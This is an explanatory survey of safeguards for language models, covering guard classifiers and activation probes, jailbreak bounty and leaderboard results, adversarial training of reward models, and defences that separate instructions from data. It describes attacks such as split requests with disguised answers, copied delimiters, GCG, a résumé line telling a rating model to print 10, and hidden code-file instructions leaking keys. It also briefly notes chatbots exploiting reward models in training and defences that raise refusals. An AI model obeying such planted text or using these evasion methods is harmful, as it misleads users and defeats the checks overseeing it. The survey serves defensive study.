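The first version that outsiders attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a field. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

Because the threshold was so strict, this result is weak evidence that the classifiers could tell harmful text from harmless text. Sharma and colleagues provided better evidence when they later replayed a sample of the participants' attacks against improved classifiers trained on the same rules. Fewer attacks succeeded, even though the new classifiers refused only about 1.74% of traffic. Changing the threshold alone could not have reduced both successful attacks and refusals. However, the participants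 never had a chance to attack the improved classifiers.

Classifiers trained only to block information about chemical weapons raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an estimate based on only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. They increased the computation required by 23.7%. The chatbot blocked over 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks with classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

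### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately, or get the chatbot to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. Such attacks tend to make the chatbot less capable. Two attacks lowered its accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. Both split up the request and disguised the answer, though the disguise did not depend on the request.

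Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, so they looked for a way to screen most of the traffic with less compute.

The final system begins with a linear probe on the activations that the chatbot computes anyway. At each token t, the probe calculates

z_t = w·h_t + b

where h_t contains the activations from every layer, and w and b are learned in training. For a chatbot with 27 billion weights, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate classifier with four billion weights takes about 8 billion.

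Training such a probe is difficult because it must score every token, but each exchange has only one label. Many harmful answers begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving those openings a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position in proportion to exp(average score). If the averages at three positions are −3, −3 and 3, the last position gets 99.5% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can then give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a single high score, as it should, because one flag is enough to stop an answer.

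When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system passes the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.2, so an attack that fools only the classifier may still fail. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

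*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives another reason to combine different kinds of classifiers. It tested Llama Guard on 22 texts that GCG had altered to fool a guard classifier with a different design. Llama Guard's average harm score for these texts was 0.78, compared with 0.05 for ordinary safe text, so the alterations made the texts look more suspicious. However, GCG had targeted only the other classifier, and an attacker who knows about both can try to fool them together.

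### Results and the criterion of success

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. A serious break is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model provides:

| System | Relative cost | Serious breaks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
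| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% for one of the company's larger models. The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the table shows a smaller drop from the researchers' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073%. It also shows that the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

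Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and nobody answered all eight questions at the half-detail level. They found one serious break, which took 30 hours. At the oldest system's rate, we would expect about four in the final system's 198,000 attempts, so this result is encouraging but could be luck. The three newer systems together had eight serious breaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. This is better evidence that the new approach helps, although the test questions, the rewards and the chatbot behind the classifiers also changed between tests.

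A bounty programme can also miss what more determined attackers would find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the system with two separate exchange classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### What a 0.05% false-alarm rate means

A false-alarm rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but harmful exchanges may be much rarer than that. Let π be the share of exchanges that are harmful, H the share of those that the system flags, and F the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

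πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and the system catches every harmful exchange but also flags 0.05% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 exchanges, it flags the harmful one and about 50 harmless ones (99,999 × 0.0005), so about one flag in 51, or 2%, is correct.

The system in the example already catches every harmful exchange, so better detection can't improve this figure. Halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it, to 3.8%. The figure also depends heavily on how common harmful exchanges are. If they made up one in 1,000 exchanges, about 67% of flags would be correct.

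The same arithmetic shows why the two stages work well together. In the month of testing, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. If it never misses a harmful exchange, one in 5,500 of the exchanges that reach the larger classifier is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 of all traffic. Among the exchanges that the combined score then flags, one in 51 is harmful. Thousands of false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one only adds some computation.

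A flag with a 2% chance of being right may be enough to justify withholding a single answer about weapons, but it would be very weak evidence for banning a user. Repeated flags are more informative. When counting attempts in the bounty programme, Cunningham and colleagues included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, 100 times the rate in ordinary traffic.

False alarms are also more common on some topics than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Even when the average rate is low, chemists and biologists can therefore face a much higher one.

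### Where probes fail

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system accepts the probe's classification when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the cases in between to a language model. This made fewer errors than sending every case to the language model, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

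The probes did poorly on inputs unlike their training data, especially long ones. Suppose a probe averages its scores over a whole prompt, and 100 harmful tokens score 5 each while all others score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2 and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.94 and the probe misses the harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem by using the highest score instead of the average. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much.

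Their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. The evidence is mixed, since adaptive attacks have defeated several other activation-based defences. The Gemini probes also read only the request, which may partly explain the difference.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that even without an attack, ordinary typing errors cause a large shift in the activation at the affected token, and that the shift fades quickly over the following tokens. Averaging over 16 tokens should dampen such shifts, but a probe that relies on the single highest score may be more exposed to them.

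### Adversarial training for models that score text

Guard classifiers are one type of model that scores text. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied three others: retrievers, which search a large collection for relevant passages; rerankers, which order the results; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training. Failure is easy to define for all three, because an irrelevant passage or a bad answer should not outscore a good one.

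The study includes PGD on embeddings and training on real altered texts. When a model sees an altered text x′, training adds the penalty

max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

where s is the score and x is the original text. If an alteration raises the score from 1 to 1.3, the penalty is 0.09. If it lowers the score, there is no penalty.

These are the attack success rates against reward models. In the first three columns, the attacker edits a bad answer until it outscores a good one. In the last, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises:

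| Training | Simple edits | Swaps chosen by gradient | Swaps chosen by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD on embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All four combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

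Training on one kind of edit gave some protection against others, but only training on inserted text reliably stopped insertions. For rerankers, training against one attack could make another easier. Training on simple edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%, and training on insertions reduced the average number of gradient-chosen swaps an attacker needed from 62 to 52. PGD on embeddings, the method most similar to adversarial training for images, gave weaker protection than training on real edits.

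The success rates are high partly because each attack could try 256 candidates in each of 512 rounds. Combined training still raised the average number of simple edits needed to fool a reward model from 98 to 276, counting failed attacks as 512.

Unlike most image classifiers, these models lost little or no accuracy. Combined training slightly improved the average results of retrievers and rerankers and lowered those of reward models from 63.3 to 62.9. But Tamber and colleagues chose the strength of each method largely by finding the lowest loss on unaltered text, which favours settings that preserve accuracy.

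Reinforcement learning from human feedback can also unintentionally create an adversary for a reward model, because the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly and can end up exploiting its mistakes. Tamber and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had undergone combined adversarial training. A separate language model compared the two copies' answers and rated the second copy's better 46.3% of the time and the first's better 42.6% of the time, with the rest ties. When training more strongly penalized departures from the original chatbot, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.

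These differences are small but statistically significant, and the second chatbot also changed less from the original. A reward model trained even more strongly had a higher loss on unaltered text than the ordinary one, but it produced chatbots about as good as those from the moderately trained version. Robustness therefore seems to have helped in a way that accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't measure.

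### How deployed safeguards compare

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four commercial models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. They combined known jailbreaking techniques in 1,000 random ways and another 500 ways chosen by an expert. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The costs below are for random search, and the lower limit of $14,000 comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026):

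| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The difference between the two pairs is far too large to be due to chance, but the zero success rates are less conclusive. After 1,000 failures, the true success rate of random combinations could still be as high as about 0.3%, and the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. All the attacks were also fixed in advance, so none adapted to the model's replies.

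The test covers each service as a whole, including the chatbot's own refusal training, so it doesn't show how much of the protection comes from guard classifiers. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. They recommend combining activation probes with separate input and output filters, because disguised text often gets past filters that read only text. All their requests were harmful, so a service that refused everything would also have had no universal jailbreaks.

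The security company Gray Swan has since tested newer models and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking chemical weapons help would have an even chance of at least one success after about 49 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's, because one success may not reveal a method that works on most requests.

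In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also counts how often models answer harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. It gives refusals more weight, so a stricter threshold alone can still raise a model's score. The index tests proprietary models through their developers' services, but runs models with downloadable weights without any guard classifier. Anyone who downloads such a model can leave the guard out, so the model's resistance to misuse has to come from its own training.

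## Teaching language models to tell instructions from data

Refusal training and guard classifiers sort text by what it asks for. Defending against prompt injection requires a different distinction, because the planted text may ask for something harmless. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that uses a language model to rate job applicants from 1 to 10. An applicant hides a line in a résumé telling the model to print 10. A filter for harmful requests isn't designed to block that line, even though it gives the employer a false score.

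Whether a sentence is an instruction depends on where it came from. "Send a reply to confirm" is an instruction when a user types it to an email assistant, but in an email that the user wants summarised, the same words are part of the text to summarise. A classifier that reads only the sentence can't tell the two cases apart. How dangerous a sentence is also depends on the system that receives it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to change a database.

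### A score for separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, treat a language model as a function g with two inputs, the instructions s and the data d. They add an extra instruction x, called a probe, either to the data or to the instructions, and compare the answers:

sep(g) = E₍s,d,x₎ [ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how much two probability distributions over answers differ. A model that responds to the probe the same way wherever the probe appears scores 0.

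Nobody can compute this average over all possible answers, so the researchers look for a witness, a word that should appear only if the model carries out the probe. In one test, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. The witness is "murder". Two quantities follow:

- **Utility:** the share of tests in which the witness appears when the probe is among the instructions.
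- **Empirical separation:** among those tests, the share in which the witness does not appear when the probe is in the data.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 probes when they appear as instructions, and 600 of those 800 when they appear as data. Its utility is 80% and its separation is 200/800 = 25%. Another model answers only 100 of the probes when they appear as instructions, and five of those 100 when they appear as data. Its separation is 95%, but its utility is only 10%, because it ignores nearly every probe wherever it appears. A high separation score therefore means little without the utility score, just as a low attack success rate means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests.

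Zverev and colleagues ran 9,160 such tests on nine models, with the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Separation scores ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%. More capable models in the same family tended to score lower (20.8% for GPT-4 and 56.6% for GPT-3.5), perhaps because they can more easily do both tasks at once.

### Delimiters and role labels

The simplest remedy, which needs no training, is to put delimiters around the data and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. With the best such prompt, GPT-4's separation rose from 20.8% to 95.3% and its utility from 83.3% to 96.6%, though GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it helped write the tests. Across seven open models, average separation rose only from 37.5% to 52.6%, and average utility fell from 67.8% to 62.3%.

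Delimiters made of ordinary text are also weak because an attacker can type them. Chen and colleagues tested an attack that copies the program's delimiters to make the original task look finished. It succeeded 96% of the time against an undefended Llama-7B, compared with 6% for a planted instruction on its own.

Chat systems use reserved tokens to label each message as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. Models learn to give more weight to text with a privileged label, so if software mistakenly puts that label on an attacker's text, the model gives that text more weight too. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) concludes that correct labelling is now a security requirement.

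### A priority order among sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize instructions by source. The developer's system message comes first, then the user's messages, then text from tools such as web search.

A model can't simply ignore everything below the top rank, since that would include the user's requests. Wallace and colleagues therefore distinguish lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones from those that conflict with them. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a user's request to speak Spanish fits, while a demand to sell a car for $1 does not. They built training examples for both cases:

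- **Instructions that fit:** They split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to answer as if the whole request had come from the top.
- **Instructions that conflict:** The model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't go on.

For web pages, Wallace and colleagues used a simpler rule and treated every instruction as one to ignore. To generate training examples, they used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write injections that fooled the original model. This is closer to adversarial training than using a fixed list of attacks. But they trained the attacking model against the original model, not the hardened one, and left more explicit adversarial training to future work.

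Resistance to attacks that extract the system message improved by 63%, and resistance to kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks, improved by up to 34%. General ability hardly changed. The model did worse than the baseline on two tests of harmless requests, one with questions about the system message and one with permitted requests worded like jailbreaks, so some of the improvement against jailbreaks may come from a greater tendency to refuse. The paper reports no separation scores.

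*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and makes the training loss depend on how serious a violation is.

### Training on planted instructions

StruQ has only two ranks, prompt and data, and the model should never follow an instruction in the data. A program in front of the model separates the two with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. Close imitations can still get through, so the model has to learn in training not to be fooled by them. Chen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on ordinary examples, about half of them unchanged. In most of the others, they add an instruction from another training example to the data, sometimes after a fake answer that makes the first task look finished. The loss is

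−log P(r | p, d + planted instruction)

where p is the prompt, d the data and r the correct answer to p alone.

The table gives attack success rates. The last row measures ordinary ability, as the share of answers that a judge model preferred to those of a reference model:

| | Llama-7B, undefended | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended | StruQ on Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction alone | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
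| Copied delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Injections refined by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |
| Answers preferred | 67.2% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 78.7% |

StruQ stopped nearly all of the handwritten attacks with almost no loss of ability, but GCG still succeeded more than half the time. Chen and colleagues point out that their method joins existing examples without searching for the worst case, so it isn't adversarial training in the traditional sense. The attacks that got through used such a search, and most of the injections the other language model wrote were closely tied to the task.

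*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the delimiters and the filter but trains on pairs of answers. For each input with a planted instruction, y₊ answers the real prompt and y₋ answers the planted one. The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the loss

−log σ( β · [ log(P(y₊)/P₀(y₊)) − log(P(y₋)/P₀(y₋)) ] )

P₀ is the probability under the model before this training, σ is the function that guard classifiers use to turn a score into a probability, and β is a constant. The loss starts at −log 0.5 = 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of y₊ and halves that of y₋, the bracketed term is log 4 and the loss falls to −log 0.8 = 0.22. Unlike StruQ's loss, which only rewards the right answer, this one also directly penalises obeying the planted instruction.

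According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign cut the success of both handwritten attacks and GCG to about zero. The paper also presents attacks designed around the models' architecture that break fine-tuned defences of this kind. SecAlign's training examples also don't get harder as the model improves, because a program builds them once by joining strings. Of these examples, 90% contain a plain planted instruction and 10% contain text that falsely presents the task as finished.

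Neither paper's main tests use the separation score, but Zverev and colleagues applied DPO to similar pairs. Average separation on the seven open models rose to 95.5%, while utility fell to 50.0%. Before training, Llama-3-8B answered 86.0% of the probes when they appeared as instructions, and about 60% in both positions, as instructions and as data. After training, the figures were 51.6% and 0.8%. If training had only made the model more cautious, a threshold strict enough to cut the first figure to 51.6% would have left the second at around 21%, by the same calculation as for refusals. The model therefore learned to tell instructions from data much better, but it also stopped following many instructions it should have followed.

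### Marking data in the embeddings

In an ordinary language model, a word has the same embedding whether it is part of an instruction or part of the data, so the model has to work out its role from context. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, put the role into the embedding itself. They rotate the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, which only requires swapping neighbouring values and changing some signs:

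(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

A token with the embedding (3, 1) in an instruction has the embedding (−1, 3) in the data, which is the same vector rotated by 90 degrees. The software around the model decides what counts as data, such as the contents of all emails, so someone who writes an email can't prevent the rotation.

The researchers fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 ordinary examples. They included no attacks at all, either fixed or refreshed. The comparison models had the same training with delimiters and an explanatory prompt. In each cell, the first figure is for the comparison model and the second for ASIDE. The last two columns give attack success rates on two collections of planted instructions:

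| Model | Separation | Utility | BIPIA-text | StruQ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% → 81.0% | 38.8% → 39.1% | 19.0% → 4.8% | 44.3% → 43.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% → 80.9% | 60.3% → 61.9% | 15.8% → 3.0% | 45.3% → 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% → 64.1% | 71.7% → 72.6% | 18.3% → 14.5% | 60.3% → 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% → 71.4% | 58.9% → 66.3% | 10.2% → 2.8% | 47.0% → 8.1% |

Separation improved on these four models with no loss of utility, so greater caution can't explain the improvement. The other two models also separated instructions from data better, but their utility fell, from 70.3% to 63.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% on Mistral 7B. The paper treats Mistral as the only exception, although Llama's seven-point drop isn't small either. Ratings of general answers changed by less than three points for all six models.

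Averaged over the six models, ASIDE reduced the attack success rate on BIPIA-text from 14.7% to 4.9%, but on a harder version of the StruQ attacks only from 45% to 36%. StruQ's own training had brought the success rate of this type of attack close to zero, so marking the data seems to help less than training on examples with planted instructions. All these attacks were fixed in advance, and attacks optimized against ASIDE could give quite different results.

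One experiment supports the claim that the rotation causes the improvement. When the researchers left only the planted text's embeddings unrotated, the model obeyed that text almost twice as often. But a detectable label isn't enough by itself. An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned vector to the data embeddings. It did not consistently improve separation, even though a simple classifier could perfectly tell its instruction and data tokens apart at the first layer. Similarly, some chatbots represent a request as harmful but answer it anyway.

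### The argument that perfect prevention is impossible

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can make an ordinary language model completely safe from prompt injection. They define a property that a secure model should have. Its decisions to refuse, use a tool or write to memory may depend on what untrusted text means, but not on how someone has encoded it, for instance in different characters or with meaningless tokens added. Their argument has three premises:

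1. **Instructions and data share one space of representations.** If the two kinds of text produce overlapping distributions, even the best possible test of where a representation came from is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between them. With a TV of 0.9, the error is 5%.
2. **Untrusted text reaches the decision.** The attention layers mix information from the data into the activations that determine what the model does next.
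3. **Training covers finitely many encodings.** The same content has endless possible encodings, so an attacker can always find one that training did not include.

They conclude that no mechanism inside the shared space can guarantee the property.

The first premise certainly holds for single embeddings, because a word like "the" has the same vector everywhere. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for inner activations, which also reflect context. To support this, they measured Llama 3.1 8B and found that instructions and user messages were most distinct at layer 8 and less so near the output. However, they didn't measure distance as total variation, so their results can't show that the distributions overlap.

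The last step of the proof has a larger gap. It infers that the model fails on some untrained encoding from the fact that training on other encodings doesn't guarantee correct behaviour there. But a model could learn to make decisions about tools from the trusted instructions alone, and then behave correctly on encodings it had never seen. The property also differs from resistance to injection, since a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however encoded, would satisfy it.

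The weaker conclusion that finite training and testing can't by themselves guarantee security still holds. The same is true of image classifiers, where a failed attack proves little and a guarantee requires a separate proof.

Pant and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't apply to ASIDE because attackers can't forge its labels. ASIDE's rotated embeddings do remove the theorem's first premise at the input, where a word in the data no longer has the same vector as the same word in an instruction. The other two premises still hold, because the data still reaches the decision through attention and fine-tuning still covers only some encodings. Nothing ensures that later layers use the label either, and ASIDE models still followed many planted instructions, so an architecture can fall outside the theorem without being secure.

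The argument allows for useful partial protection, as Pant and colleagues acknowledge, so it is compatible with StruQ's reduction of one attack's success rate from 96% to 0%.

### What defences cost in faithfulness to the data

A model can avoid obeying a planted instruction either by treating it as data or by ignoring that text altogether. Neither attack success rates nor the separation score distinguishes between the two. In translation, for example, a model that ignores every sentence resembling a command produces an incomplete translation, even though it obeys none of those commands.

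Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built 1,168 tests to distinguish whether a model obeys an instruction embedded in a text, treats it as data or ignores it. The tasks are translating or editing a text and listing or counting the entities in it. In one test, the model has to list the universities in a text that also contains the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the question answers "California". One that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it lists only the other universities.

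These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The SecAlign row refers to a later version, Meta SecAlign, and DefensiveTokens puts a few specially trained tokens in front of the prompt:

| Defence | Obeyed | Ignored | Treated as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

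The rows don't add up to 100% because a model can both obey a question and treat it as data, or do neither.

SecAlign and DefensiveTokens were almost equally secure, but DefensiveTokens ignored the planted text more often. In the tests where the undefended model obeyed the planted text, SecAlign treated it as data in 54.0% and ignored it in 36.6%, while DefensiveTokens treated it as data in 26.8% and ignored it in 60.3%.

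Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of tests in which the model doesn't obey the planted text, and fidelity as the share in which it doesn't ignore that text. None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting did very well on both. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, at 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. SecAlign raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%.

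This definition makes the trade-off look worse than it is. An output that neither includes nor omits the planted text in the expected way, such as a bare "California", still counts towards fidelity. Undefended Llama 3.3 70B treated the planted text as data in only 57.1% of tests, although its fidelity was 96.5%. SecAlign raised that share to 70.1%, so by this stricter measure it made the model both more secure and more faithful. ASIDE and DefensiveTokens, however, reduced faithful processing on both models Hermon and colleagues tested them on.

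Further training can reduce this drawback. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller SecAlign model to prefer treating planted text as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing, a task left out of this training, the model then treated planted text as data 80.6% of the time, up from 43.2%, and obeyed it 0.7% of the time, down from 1.1%. However, training and testing used the same kind of planted questions, and no attacker adapted to the model, so the improvement may not hold under attack.

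How cautious a system should be also depends on what each mistake costs. If α is the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, dropping it is the better choice when

α > C_drop / (C_drop + C_obey)

where C_drop is the cost of losing harmless text and C_obey the cost of obeying an attack. If obeying costs 99 times as much, as it might for an agent that can make payments, the system should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. If losing text costs 99 times as much, as it might in a translation program without other powers, it should keep anything below 99%.

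### Limits on what an agent may do

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, however well it has learned to separate instructions from data. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past separation that depends on the model. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues support this for many existing defences but can't establish it for future ones.

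On this view, ordinary software outside the model should check every action. If an assistant only summarises emails, the software can deny it permission to send them, so a planted instruction can't make it forward the inbox. If an agent needs both private files and internet access, the software can label the private data and block it from leaving. These limits don't depend on whether the model recognises the attack.

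These defenses depend on someone choosing the right limits, which is hard when users describe a new task in every conversation. The coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but mistakenly let one run without it. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent use that command to leak secret keys.

Permissions also can't protect the employer from the false score, because the program has to be allowed to print a number. The employer's only protection is a model that treats the résumé as data.
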